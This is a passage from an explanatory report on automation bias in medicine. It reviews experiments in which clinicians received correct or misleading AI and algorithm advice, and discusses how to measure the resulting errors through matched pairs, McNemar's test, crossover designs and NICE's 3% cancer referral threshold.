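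After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, doctors' answers matched a wrong suggestion 17 percentage points more often when it was displayed. The 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 2.7 points to an increase of 36.8, so the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with no effect or a very large one, and a bigger study would be needed to tell which is right.

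The comparison has two further limits. Doctors could match a wrong suggestion more often without making more wrong diagnoses, if some of them replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. The program's prompts could also change the conversation from which it drew its suggestions, so the 51 consultations may have differed from the 47 in other ways. Medsys AI, which makes the program, is among the authors' affiliations, although the three doctors who judged the diagnoses did not know which ones came from consultations with the display.

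For a decision with two options, the calculation is:

excess error rate = error rate with wrong advice − error rate on comparable cases without advice.

The excess is a net figure. Suppose 100 patients have misleading estimates, and clinicians on their own would decide 60 of these cases correctly and 40 wrongly. The estimates lead clinicians to overturn 20 of the correct decisions, but clinicians also correct three of their own mistakes after an implausible estimate prompts them to look again. They end up with 57 wrong decisions instead of 40, an excess of 17. If such corrections are rare, the excess is close to the number of correct decisions overturned.

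Goddard applied the same logic to four older healthcare experiments that compared clinicians who had wrong computer output with a control group that had none. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with the output and 172 of 407 without it. Her pooled analysis found a relative increase in risk of 26%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 44%. In absolute terms, the error rate rose by about 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%. In three of the studies, doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation, which was presented simultaneously with the recording. In the fourth, nurses checked drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten, so that study was not really a test of advice.

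The 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used made-up AI suggestions and included no unaided readings, so there is no baseline error rate to subtract. The presentation was again simultaneous, with each mammogram shown alongside a suggested score on the standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Moderately experienced readers rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong.

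That gap of more than 56 points combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 35 points and the correct ones raised it by about 21. If they would have rated 40% correctly, most of the gap would come from the correct suggestions. The experiment shows that the suggestions strongly influenced readers, but not how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done with none.

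In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from images whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). Participants worked first without AI and then with a right or wrong recommendation shown alongside the image, so the aided phase used simultaneous presentation. Across 1,338 decisions, correct recommendations were associated with ten times the odds of a correct decision.

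If half of clinicians' decisions were correct when the recommendation was wrong, the odds of a correct decision would be 1 to 1. Ten times those odds is 10 to 1, or about 91% correct, so tenfold odds do not mean that clinicians were right ten times as often. Like Dratsch's gap, this ratio compares decisions made with right and wrong advice. Introducing the AI had no clear overall effect compared with the unaided phase, as expected if the gains from right recommendations roughly offset the losses from wrong ones.

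A mammography study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 makes it possible to subtract unaided errors from aided ones separately for each kind of wrong advice. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes the participants as ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas on the image, so the advice appeared with the case. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases with false alarms, far higher proportions than a working screening service would see.

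On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On the cases where the AI gave false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they made fewer errors with the false marks than without them.

The table compares error rates with and without wrong advice in the studies that measured both. The copilot figures are the adjusted rates of diagnoses that matched the wrong suggestion.

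| Source | Wrong advice | When it appeared | Errors with it | Errors without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard, four studies | Wrong computer output | With the case | 54% | 42% | +12 |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | No alert about a dangerous medicine | No alert after the order | 78% | 49% | +29 |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | Alert about a safe medicine | After the order | 64% | 7% | +57 |
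| Cusacovich and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis | Throughout the consultation | 56% | 39% | +17 |
| AuntMinnie | Cancer left unmarked | With the image | 61% | 29% | +32 |
| AuntMinnie | False alarm | With the image | 61% | 79% | −18 |

In the prescribing experiment, the method of counting determines whether missing or false alerts appear more harmful. The raw error rate was 78% with missing alerts and 64% with false ones. But students without software overlooked nearly half of the dangerous medicines and hardly ever left out the safe one. When these baseline error rates are subtracted, false alerts added about twice as many errors as missing alerts did.

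Missing and false alerts have nearly the same effect if the excess is divided by the share of decisions that students got right without software, because only those could go wrong. Missing alerts then spoiled about 56% of the correct decisions and false alerts about 61%, assuming that wrong software never led a student to correct a mistake. A hospital estimating how many patients a faulty system would harm needs the difference in percentage points, while a psychologist studying how easily people give way to wrong advice would look at the share of correct decisions lost.

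The two effects are also hard to separate in that experiment. Every scenario with faulty software combined a missing alert with a false one, and each contained just one dangerous medicine. Students who had dealt with the false alert may have stopped looking because they thought they had found the problem.

The alerts appeared only after a student had entered a medication order, which resembles showing a risk estimate after the clinician's own judgement, yet false alerts still added 57 points. This is not strong evidence against asking for a first judgement, because the students were entering medicines from a list and nobody asked them to assess whether each one was safe before the alert appeared. Entering an order this way takes much less thought than estimating a patient's risk of cancer.

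The mammography readers seem to show the opposite pattern, in which missing marks did harm but false marks did not. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that false alarms pose comparatively little risk to radiologists' judgement. The data support this only weakly, because readers had already misjudged 79% of the false-alarm cases without the AI, which left few correct decisions that false marks could change.

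The marks may also have reassured the readers. The tool displayed a mark whenever its score reached 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. On one healthy woman's mammogram, it displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wrongly flagged an area as suspicious fell from six out of ten to two. A reader could reasonably take a score of 10 to mean that cancer is unlikely, even though the researchers counted the mark as a false positive. The same ambiguity arises whenever researchers classify a risk estimate by a threshold but clinicians read it as a number.

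The eye tracking is only weak evidence about why readers missed more cancers with the AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, they fixated on 0.44 points per second with its help and 0.47 without it. Hall quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers searched less when the AI marked nothing. But the drop in fixation rate is small next to the 32-point fall in sensitivity, and it does not show that searching less caused the misses. The two news reports also differ on whether the readers' slightly shorter fixations occurred on the missed cancers or on the false alarms.

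*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice but were led to believe it came from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Even a reliable excess error rate therefore measures the effect of wrong advice, not deference to computers in particular, and some of the excess would probably remain if a colleague had given the advice.

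The error rates in the older sequential studies and the simultaneous copilot study are counted differently, so comparing them does not show that asking for a judgement first prevents most errors. In the sequential studies, clinicians overturned their decisions in 6% to 11% of all cases, including those with correct advice, and this figure leaves out errors they had already made. In the copilot study, doctors matched the wrong diagnosis in 57% of the consultations where the suggestion was wrong, and this figure includes errors they would have made without seeing it. As a share of all consultations, doctors matched a wrong suggestion in 20.7% with the display and 15.8% without it, a net difference of about 5 points. That is no larger than the rates in the sequential studies, but it does not show that simultaneous presentation is safer, because the tasks and the quality of the advice were different.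 A fair test would give clinicians the same cases and the same misleading estimates in both orders, and compare their final decisions.

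## Matched pairs and other study designs

To attribute an error to a misleading estimate, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided with a correct estimate, all else being equal. Nobody can observe both decisions, because a clinician who has already judged a patient cannot judge her afresh. The nearest substitute is a matched pair of decisions that are alike in the difficulty of the case and the skill of the clinician, but where one estimate is correct and the other is misleading.

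A study of timing has to hold more factors constant. Clinicians in both orders must see the same patients with the same estimates in the same format, and they need equal time and equal reason to trust the calculator. In the sequential order, clinicians also see each case twice, because the patient's details reappear with the estimate. If they decide better than colleagues who saw everything at once, the reason may be the second look rather than their earlier commitment to a judgement. Researchers could check this by asking some clinicians in the simultaneous order to review the case again before they answer.

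### Building the pairs

The most direct method is to show the same case to different clinicians, with a correct estimate for some and a misleading one for others. For example, half of a group of GPs, chosen at random, would see Mrs Ward's case with an estimate of 5%, and the rest would see it with 1%. Because both halves see the same case, its difficulty cannot explain a difference in their decisions.

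In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues wrote a matched pair of findings for each of nine chest X-rays, one correct and one plausible but wrong, and presented them as the output of an AI. Each of 34 medical students diagnosed all nine patients, three with correct findings, three with wrong ones and three with none, assigned at random. The students were right in 60% of cases without findings, 81% with correct ones and 49% with wrong ones. Comparison with the unaided cases splits the 32-point gap into a gain of 21 points from correct advice and a loss of 11 from wrong advice. The loss is uncertain because each condition had only 102 diagnoses, which gives the difference a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

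Whether an estimate misleads depends on how it compares with the patient's true risk, so to make it mislead in only one version of a case, researchers have to change either the estimate or the patient. If they make up the estimate, they can choose whether it is right or wrong, but its errors may not resemble those of a real calculator. They could instead leave the estimate at 1% and change the patient, so that Mrs Ward has lost weight in one version and not in the other. The 1% would then mislead only in the version with the weight loss, and for a realistic reason, but one version of the patient may be harder to judge than the other.

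Researchers can also give each clinician two cases of equal difficulty, one with a correct estimate and one with a misleading one. This removes differences between clinicians from the comparison, and those differences can be large. Some GPs refer patients much more readily than others, and those who refer readily for one cancer tend to do so for another. The two cases will never be perfectly equal, so researchers should decide at random, for each clinician, which case gets the misleading estimate. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a pharmacist judged one of the nine dangerous prescriptions potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. The researchers allocated the scenarios at random for each student, so the worst ones were not systematically paired with the faulty software.

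If each clinician can judge only one case, researchers can pair clinicians with similar experience and show one of each pair the misleading estimate. But years in practice are a poor guide to skill, and an even poorer guide to how readily a GP refers patients. A better method would be to pair clinicians by their decisions on a few practice cases without estimates, then toss a coin to decide which of the two sees the misleading estimate.

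### When the misleading cases are harder

Studies that use a real algorithm's own mistakes can overstate automation bias, because clinicians often find the same cases difficult. Suppose that clinicians working alone misjudge 20% of the patients for whom the algorithm is right and 40% of those for whom it is wrong. Even if they ignored the algorithm completely, their error rate would be 20 percentage points higher with misleading estimates than with correct ones.

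The best check is to have clinicians judge both sets of cases without any estimate. If their error rates differ, the cases are not matched. Researchers can also ask how difficult each case was, but those ratings should come from clinicians who have not seen the advice, because it could affect their ratings. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports difficulty ratings for cases on which an AI's predictions were inaccurate. The average was 1.17 among clinicians working alone, 1.20 among those who saw the predictions and 1.27 among those using a version that withheld them. The confidence intervals overlap, so the differences may be due to chance. Among clinicians working alone, physicians gave lower ratings (1.14) than advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners (1.25), so two cases that are equally hard for one profession may not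 be for another.

A small pilot cannot establish that two cases are equally difficult. If 30 clinicians judge each case and 30% get each one wrong, the true error rates could still differ by 20 points. Cases with equal error rates can also differ in how easily clinicians change their minds. Clinicians may be unsure about one case but confident about the other, even when they are wrong. A misleading estimate would probably sway more of them in the first case, so researchers should also match cases on clinicians' confidence.

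### A worked example

Suppose that 100 clinicians each judge one matched pair, with a correct estimate for one case and a misleading estimate for the other.

| | Right with the correct estimate | Wrong with the correct estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the misleading estimate | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Wrong with the misleading estimate | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Seventy clinicians were right both times or wrong both times, so they provide no evidence about which estimate led to more errors. The other 30 made an error with only one of the two. If misleading estimates did no more harm than correct ones, these 30 should divide about equally, but 24 erred only with the misleading estimate and 6 only with the correct one. McNemar's test measures how far the division is from equal:

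McNemar's statistic = (24 − 6)² ÷ (24 + 6) = 324 ÷ 30 = 10.8.

If the kind of estimate made no difference, a division this unequal would occur in about one study in a thousand.

The test has several versions. The exact version adds up the probabilities of every division at least as unequal as the observed one, and the mid-*p* version does the same but counts only half the probability of the observed division. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions across 9,595 scenarios and found the exact one far too cautious. They recommend the mid-*p* version, or the simple formula above if a slightly higher rate of false positives is acceptable. In the example, all three give a *p*-value close to 0.001. The choice matters more in small studies. In one study they reanalysed, eight of 21 children changed status after a transplant,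 seven in one direction and one in the other. The simple formula gives a *p*-value of 0.034 and the exact version gives 0.070, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

The matched odds ratio is 24 ÷ 6 = 4, so for a given clinician the odds of an error are about four times as high with a misleading estimate as with a correct one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 9.8. Clinicians made 34 errors with misleading estimates and 16 with correct ones, a difference of 18 percentage points. Separating the harm of misleading estimates from the benefit of correct ones would again require a third case, judged without an estimate.

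Only pairs with different results count, so a study of 100 clinicians may provide very little information. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that GPs reversed their referral decisions 3% of the time after seeing the algorithm's estimate. If the kind of estimate changed the result in 3% of pairs, researchers would need about 1,000 pairs to get the 30 with different results in this example.

Researchers cannot get enough pairs for McNemar's test simply by giving ten clinicians 100 pairs each, because the test treats pairs as independent and one credulous clinician could produce many of the errors. In the prescribing experiment, the researchers ran separate tests for easy, interrupted and complex scenarios, so that each student contributed one pair to each test, and did not test the pooled results. Kostopoulou and colleagues, whose 157 GPs each judged 20 patients, used a regression that gives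 every GP and every patient description its own baseline.

### From the effect of advice to the effect of timing

The 100 clinicians in the example saw the estimates together with the cases. Suppose that another 100 judge the same pairs in the sequential order, and that 14 of them err only with the misleading estimate and 6 only with the correct one. Misleading estimates are then followed by 8 percentage points more errors than correct ones, compared with 18 points in the simultaneous order. The effect of timing is the difference between these two differences:

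When the estimate is shown with the case, the error rate is 18 points higher with misleading estimates than with correct ones. When the estimate is shown after the clinician's own judgement, the difference is 8 points. The increase in errors with misleading estimates is therefore 10 points larger when the estimate is shown with the case.

McNemar's statistic for the sequential group is 64 ÷ 20 = 3.2, with a *p*-value of about 0.07. The effect is statistically significant only in the simultaneous group, but this does not show that the sequential order prevents automation bias, because neither test compares the groups with each other. The confidence interval for the 10-point difference between the groups runs from about −3 to 23, so the result is compatible with no effect of timing.

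A study would need about 70 clinicians for an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point effect of misleading estimates in the simultaneous order, and about 720 for the same chance of detecting the 10-point effect of timing. Timing requires more clinicians partly because the results from both groups vary by chance and each group contains only half of the clinicians. Detecting an effect of timing therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of advice of the same size. The effect of timing is also likely to be smaller, and an effect half the size requires another fourfold increase. Giving each clinician several pairs reduces these numbers, but not in proportion, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other.

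A large effect of timing on this measure can accompany a rise in overall errors. Suppose that 16 clinicians in the sequential group erred on both cases. Their group's error rates would be 30% with misleading estimates and 22% with correct ones, against 34% and 16% in the simultaneous group. The sequential order would have prevented 4 errors per 100 misleading estimates and caused 6 per 100 correct ones. Both changes shrink the gap between the two error rates, but if one estimate in ten is misleading, the overall error rate would rise from 17.8% to 22.8%. Clinicians who ignored the calculator would show no automation bias by this measure. Studies of timing therefore need to report the two error rates separately, with enough cases to compare each reliably.

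### Parallel groups, crossovers and repeated readings

Researchers also have to decide whether each clinician works in one order or both. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials that compared decisions with and without an algorithm's help, more than half of them in medicine. In 124 trials, each person worked in one condition throughout, and in 65 each person worked in both. In another 21, people did every task without the algorithm and then with it. An AI tool classified the trials first, and Wang corrected the type of design 95 times, so these counts depend heavily on one person's checking.

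| Design | What each clinician does | Advantage | Weakness in a study of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel groups | Works in one order throughout | Experience of one order cannot affect the other | Differences between clinicians add noise |
| Crossover | Works in both orders, usually with a gap between them | Each clinician serves as her own comparison | Memories and habits carry over |
| Reading without, then with advice | Answers, sees the advice and answers again | Quick and cheap | There is no simultaneous order to compare |

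With parallel groups, the number of clinicians matters more than the number of patients. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* points out that a model changes a physician's routine, so its effects cluster by physician or practice. A trial with 2,000 patients and ten GPs in each group could easily have more cautious GPs in one group than in the other.

A crossover design deals with that problem. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, eight readers interpreted every scan twice, in sessions at least eight weeks apart. They had the software for half of the scans in each session. The researchers balanced the order and shuffled the cases for each reader. In *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases*, nine observers read first without the software's images and then with them, while another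 nine did the reverse. The sessions were more than 30 days apart.

The third design needs no gap between the two judgements, because the clinician is meant to remember the case. In *Use of a Decision Support Tool on Prognosis of Work Ability*, 29 Dutch insurance physicians predicted whether claimants would be able to work, then saw a model's prediction and answered again. Their first answers served as the control. But, as in the older sequential studies that Goddard reviewed, this comparison counts anything they would have noticed on reflection as an effect of the model. The design can show how much people change their answers after advice, but not whether they would have done better with the advice from the start.

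### Memory and carry-over

Crossover studies leave a gap between readings, called a washout period, so that clinicians forget the cases. A doctor who recognises a patient may repeat an earlier answer or recall the algorithm's estimate. According to *Validation of digital microscopy*, the gaps in pathology studies range from a few days to many months. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* suggests that seven weeks should be adequate, and also recommends shuffling the images and balancing the order of the conditions. Researchers can also test for recall directly. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, readers reported on chest X-rays, then viewed a second series at least a day later and had to say which patients they remembered.

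Carry-over includes any lasting effect of the earlier condition, such as habits that remain after clinicians have forgotten the patients. *Automated versus human scoring of the Rey-Osterrieth Complex Figure Test* cites a multicentre study in which endoscopists who routinely used AI to find polyps became worse at colonoscopy without it. That study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. A washout of a few weeks would not remove an effect of this kind.

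In a crossover study of timing, habits from the first period may carry over into the second. A GP who has spent a month writing down her own risk estimate before seeing the calculator's may keep forming one in her head when the calculator's is on the screen from the start. A GP who starts by seeing the calculator's estimate with the case may come to rely on it and put less thought into her initial answers in the second period. Having half of the GPs start with each order cancels these effects only if they are equally strong. Otherwise, the safest comparison uses only the first period, which turns the crossover into a parallel-group study and leaves half of its data unused.

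### Barinov's breast ultrasound study

*Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), an early direct comparison of the two orders, has all of these difficulties. Three breast radiologists assessed ultrasound images of 500 lesions. An AI gave each lesion a score from 0 to 1 and placed it in one of four categories from benign to malignant. Biopsies or a year of follow-up had shown which lesions were cancers.

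The radiologists began with the sequential order, rating each lesion on their own and then again after seeing the AI's assessment. Four weeks later they rated 450 of the lesions with the AI's assessment visible from the start, and the other 50 without it. Barinov and colleagues call the simultaneous arrangement "independent" reading.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AI alone scored 0.86.

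| Reader's experience | Unaided | Sequential | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| More than 10 years | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| More than 5 years | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

All three did best with the simultaneous order. Barinov and colleagues suggest that radiologists who had already formed an opinion resisted AI output that contradicted it. Earlier studies had found little difference between the orders, but most tested software that marks suspicious areas. A reader can easily add a marked area to her own list, but she has to give up her own diagnosis to accept a contrary one.

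This explanation is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. Everyone did the sequential readings first, so by the second session they had practised on all 500 lesions and had seen the AI's assessment of each. Four weeks may not have been enough to forget them. The radiologists read 50 lesions again without the AI. Those readings could have shown whether practice alone had made the radiologists more accurate, but the researchers used them to measure consistency. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order may have introduced a "slight reader bias". At least one author is affiliated with Koios Medical, a company that develops ultrasound AI.

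The reported *p*-values compare each order with unaided reading, not with the other order. For the least experienced radiologist, the improvement was statistically significant with the simultaneous order (*p* = 0.016) but not with the sequential order (*p* = 0.053), although accuracy was nearly the same in both (0.799 and 0.786). Three readers are too few to represent radiologists in general.

Even a sound result of this kind would not show which order protects better against misleading advice. The AI was more accurate than any of the radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more closely would raise their average accuracy. Barinov and colleagues did not report separate results for the lesions that the AI got wrong. If their finding is real, it mostly shows that radiologists benefit less from good advice in the sequential order.

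### What clinicians learn during the study

Clinicians who notice mistakes adjust their trust, so the share of misleading estimates in an experiment affects how much they rely on the rest. Matched pairs make this worse when every clinician sees as many misleading estimates as correct ones, because no hospital would tolerate a tool that was wrong half the time. In the X-ray experiment by Lyell and colleagues, half of the AI findings were wrong, but the researchers had told students only that the AI had occasionally been incorrect. Students who noticed how often it was wrong had good reason to stop trusting it, so the experiment may underestimate how often people would follow a reliable tool's rare mistakes.

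The timing of an algorithm's errors also matters. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which early errors made people sceptical of an algorithm's later advice. Dratsch's mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may have made the radiologists easier to mislead than if they had seen the tool fail early on.

A study can keep misleading estimates rare by hiding each matched pair among other cases. With one pair and 18 other cases that have correct estimates, only one estimate in 20 misleads, but each clinician must make 20 decisions to provide one pair. In a study of timing, two groups that see the same share of misleading estimates may still not trust the calculator equally, because clinicians who write down their own answer first may notice its mistakes more often. The sequential group might then do better partly because its members learned sooner to distrust the calculator.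 That would be a real effect of the order, but it would appear only after several cases, so a study with one pair per clinician would not detect it.

### Effects of repeated exposure

Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review examined whether the effect of an algorithm changed with repeated use or persisted after its removal. In their July 2026 paper, they propose that trials estimate four effects. Suppose four groups of GPs are each seeing their fiftieth patient. GPs who have never had a calculator decide correctly 70% of the time, compared with 80% for those who see it for the first time on that patient, 76% for those who have had it for all fifty, and 66% for those who had it for the first 49 and then lost it.

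| Effect | Comparison at the fiftieth patient | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the calculator, against never had it | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Immediate | Has it for the first time, against never had it | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Always had it, against has it for the first time | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Skilling | Has just lost it, against never had it | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show that the calculator was useful, but not that GPs were benefiting less from it over time. They might have come to trust it too much or begun to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Separate error rates for misleading and correct estimates would also help, because growing trust should lead to more errors when estimates are misleading, and growing neglect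 to more errors when they are correct.

To estimate all four effects, they propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some clinicians always have the algorithm and some never do. The rest either gain it or lose it during the trial, at staggered times. Researchers can compare clinicians with different histories of access to it at any point in the trial.

Many trials instead decide at random for each patient whether to show the algorithm's output. Clinicians in such a trial have the algorithm for only some of their patients, so they develop less of a habit than they would if a hospital installed it for everyone. Wang and Baiocchi model a clinician who becomes more likely to agree with the algorithm the more she has used it. In a long trial, the estimate of the global effect is then wrong by

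−(1 − *p*) × (2*m* − 1) × *h*,

where *p* is the share of patients for whom she sees the output, *m* is the share of recommendations that are correct, and *h* is how much constant use raises her chance of agreeing with the algorithm. With *p* = 0.5, *m* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.2, the error is −0.08, so the trial underestimates the benefit by 8 percentage points.

Growing automation bias appears here as a benefit because the model assumes that a clinician's tendency to agree with the algorithm does not depend on whether the algorithm is right. Agreeing more often with a mostly correct algorithm therefore always improves her average accuracy. In the same model, growing bias is harmful when the recommendations are misleading. Constant use would add 20 percentage points to her error rate on those patients, and a trial that showed her the output half of the time would detect an increase of only 10 points.

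The double wedge avoids this bias but needs many clinicians, because it divides them among so many schedules. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it needed more than about 175 clinicians when *h* was 0.2, and more than about 833 when *h* was 0.1, to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each patient did. The median trial in their review had 89 clinicians.

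Wang and Baiocchi compare having an algorithm with not having one, but habits could also change the effect of when the algorithm's estimate is shown. In the first week, Dr Rees may think carefully before he types his own estimate. After a year, he may type a number just to make the calculator's appear, and the sequential order would then protect his patients much less than a short experiment suggested. Researchers could look for this by keeping each clinician in one order for months and comparing the two groups' errors at the start and end.

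## Guidelines as the standard of a correct decision in risk assessment

To count errors in either order of presentation, researchers need a rule for which decisions are correct, and a risk estimate does not supply one. Suppose Dr Rees puts Mrs Ward's risk of bowel cancer at 5% and refers her, and the hospital finds nothing wrong. Neither this result nor a tumour would show whether his estimate was right, because some patients with a 5% risk have cancer and most do not. Researchers can test probabilities only on groups. Among many patients given an estimate of 5%, about one in 20 should have the disease. An algorithm that passes this test is well calibrated, but its figure for Mrs Ward can still ignore her weight loss if that figure is right on average for everyone with her coded symptoms.

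Researchers can score a referral, because a GP either makes it or doesn't. But the diagnosis is a poor guide to whether the decision was good. A doctor who refers 100 patients like Mrs Ward has not made 95 mistakes. He has accepted 95 unnecessary investigations in order to find five cancers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much good and harm a referral does. Let *B* be the net benefit of referring a patient who has cancer, *C* the net harm of referring one who does not, and *p* the risk. Referral does more good than harm when

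*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

A threshold of 3% therefore implies that referring one patient with cancer justifies about 32 unnecessary referrals. Anyone who adopts the threshold accepts that value judgement, and can then call a referral correct if the patient's risk is at least 3% and incorrect if it is lower.

### The 3% threshold in England

The 3% threshold comes from NICE's 2015 guideline *Suspected cancer* (NG12), last updated on 15 April 2026. According to Cancer Research UK's *NICE (NG12) Suspected Cancer*, primary care professionals in England and Wales use the guideline. The threshold is a positive predictive value, the share of people with a given symptom or combination of symptoms who have the cancer. iatroX's *Suspected cancer*, a summary for clinicians reviewed in February 2026, still gives 3% as the level that warrants referral.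 NICE's *Update information*, the guideline's log of changes, uses the same figure in its May 2025 entry on oesophageal and stomach cancers.

GPs do not necessarily know the 3% threshold. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe the guideline as a set of procedures based on age cut-offs, with no explicit numerical threshold. They did not mention the 3% to the GPs in their experiment, and only four of the 94 who left comments brought it up. The researchers scored the GPs against this figure, but the GPs were probably following the guideline's lists of symptoms or their own sense of risk.

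Those lists and a risk calculator can disagree about a patient even if both are accurate. Suppose that 4% of people with a certain pair of symptoms have bowel cancer. A slim non-smoker with the same two symptoms and no family history may have a calculated risk of 2%. She belongs to both the 4% group and the 2% group, and the 3% threshold doesn't specify which one to use. Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* argued that NICE had given no convincing reason to apply the threshold to simple combinations of symptoms instead of a fuller assessment of risk.

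The recommended action can also change while the threshold stays the same. Until May 2025, NICE recommended that GPs arrange an urgent endoscopy directly for people with symptoms suggesting oesophageal or stomach cancer. It now recommends a suspected cancer referral. Arranging the endoscopy directly would therefore have counted as correct in April 2025 and incorrect in June. In January 2026, NICE removed a recommendation on blood tests for myeloma because it was incorrect, so a study that had used it as the standard would have marked good decisions as wrong.

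NICE partially updated *Suspected cancer* for bowel cancer in August 2023. According to iatroX, a stool test called FIT is now the main way to decide who is referred, replacing referral on symptoms alone for many low-risk patients. In the experiments with GPs, as in the example of Mrs Ward, the GP chooses only between referring on the symptoms and not referring. A GP today would often order the stool test first, and its result would change the risk.

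NICE does not require clinicians to apply its recommendations, but it expects them to take the guideline fully into account alongside the patient's needs, preferences and values. NICE's *Rationale and impact* illustrates why with prostate cancer, which often grows so slowly that it would never shorten the patient's life. Some men may therefore reasonably decline invasive tests. If a GP respects that choice, a study that scores referrals by the guideline's thresholds would count the decision as an error.

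A guideline records what an expert body recommended for a typical patient on a certain date, so it cannot show that departing from the recommendation was wrong for a particular patient. Written case descriptions partly avoid this problem because an invented patient has only the preferences that the researchers supply.

### What 157 GPs did with the estimate

Kostopoulou and colleagues used QCancer to build their case descriptions, choosing combinations of symptoms and risk factors that gave risks from 0.58% to 57.23%. Pálfi and colleagues, who analysed the same experiment, report that eight of the 20 cases had risks below 3%, four between 3% and 6%, and eight above 6%. The GPs judged each case before seeing the algorithm's estimate. They rated referral on a five-point scale, and the researchers treated 4 or 5 as a decision to refer, 1 or 2 as a decision not to, and 3 as uncertain.

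After seeing the algorithm's estimate, the GPs changed their rating in 808 of 3,140 answers (26%). Most changes were small, such as from "likely" to "highly likely". They reversed the decision in 95 answers (3%), 48 times towards referral and 47 times away from it. The share of answers that agreed with the threshold rose from 63.1% to 68.4% (odds ratio 1.45, adjusted for differences between GPs and between cases).

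That calculation counts every "uncertain" answer as wrong. When Kostopoulou and colleagues left out cases where the GP was uncertain before or after the estimate, agreement rose only from 75.2% to 77.5%, a net gain of 59 decisions. Only the 95 reversals could have produced this gain, so 77 of them must have brought GPs into line with the threshold and 18 out of line. The other 106 of the 165 additional appropriate answers came from GPs moving into and out of "uncertain".

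It is debatable whether uncertainty is an error. The researchers included the middle option because GPs sometimes need more information or a second consultation before they decide. A GP who would order a stool test first has a good reason to choose the middle option.

The GPs changed their risk estimates much more than their decisions. Pálfi and colleagues report that the average gap between the GP's estimate and the algorithm's fell from 16.5 percentage points to 6.4. The weight of advice averaged 0.54 but varied widely between answers. In the answers for which a weight could be calculated, GPs kept their original estimate in 29%, adopted the algorithm's in 27%, and ended near the middle in only 12%.

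Pálfi and colleagues also tested whether GPs dismiss an estimate that is far from their own. If so, GPs would change their estimates less after seeing a very distant one than a moderately distant one. Instead, they changed them more as the gap grew, although the increase slowed. Each extra point of distance added about 0.78 points to the change when the two estimates were close, and about 0.62 when they were 40 points apart. This suggests that GPs can't be relied on to reject a misleading estimate because it looks implausible. However, all the estimates they were shown came from a working calculator and suited the case, so the result may not hold for absurd ones.

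Large changes in GPs' risk estimates reversed few referral decisions, partly because GPs had overestimated the risk, compared with QCancer, in 70% of answers. A GP who lowers an estimate from 20% to 8% after seeing the algorithm's figure has changed it by 12 percentage points but is still above the referral threshold. GPs also resisted withdrawing referrals. Following the threshold every time would have meant referring in 60% of answers, but they chose to refer in 69% before seeing the algorithm's estimate and 68% afterwards.

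Agreement with the algorithm also made GPs more confident. The range they gave around their own figure shrank from an average of 18.5 points to 16.0 after they saw the estimate, and it shrank most when the algorithm's figure was close to their own. In a case like Mrs Ward's, a GP who had overlooked the weight loss could become surer of a wrong figure because the algorithm's was close to it.

### Discrimination and willingness to refer

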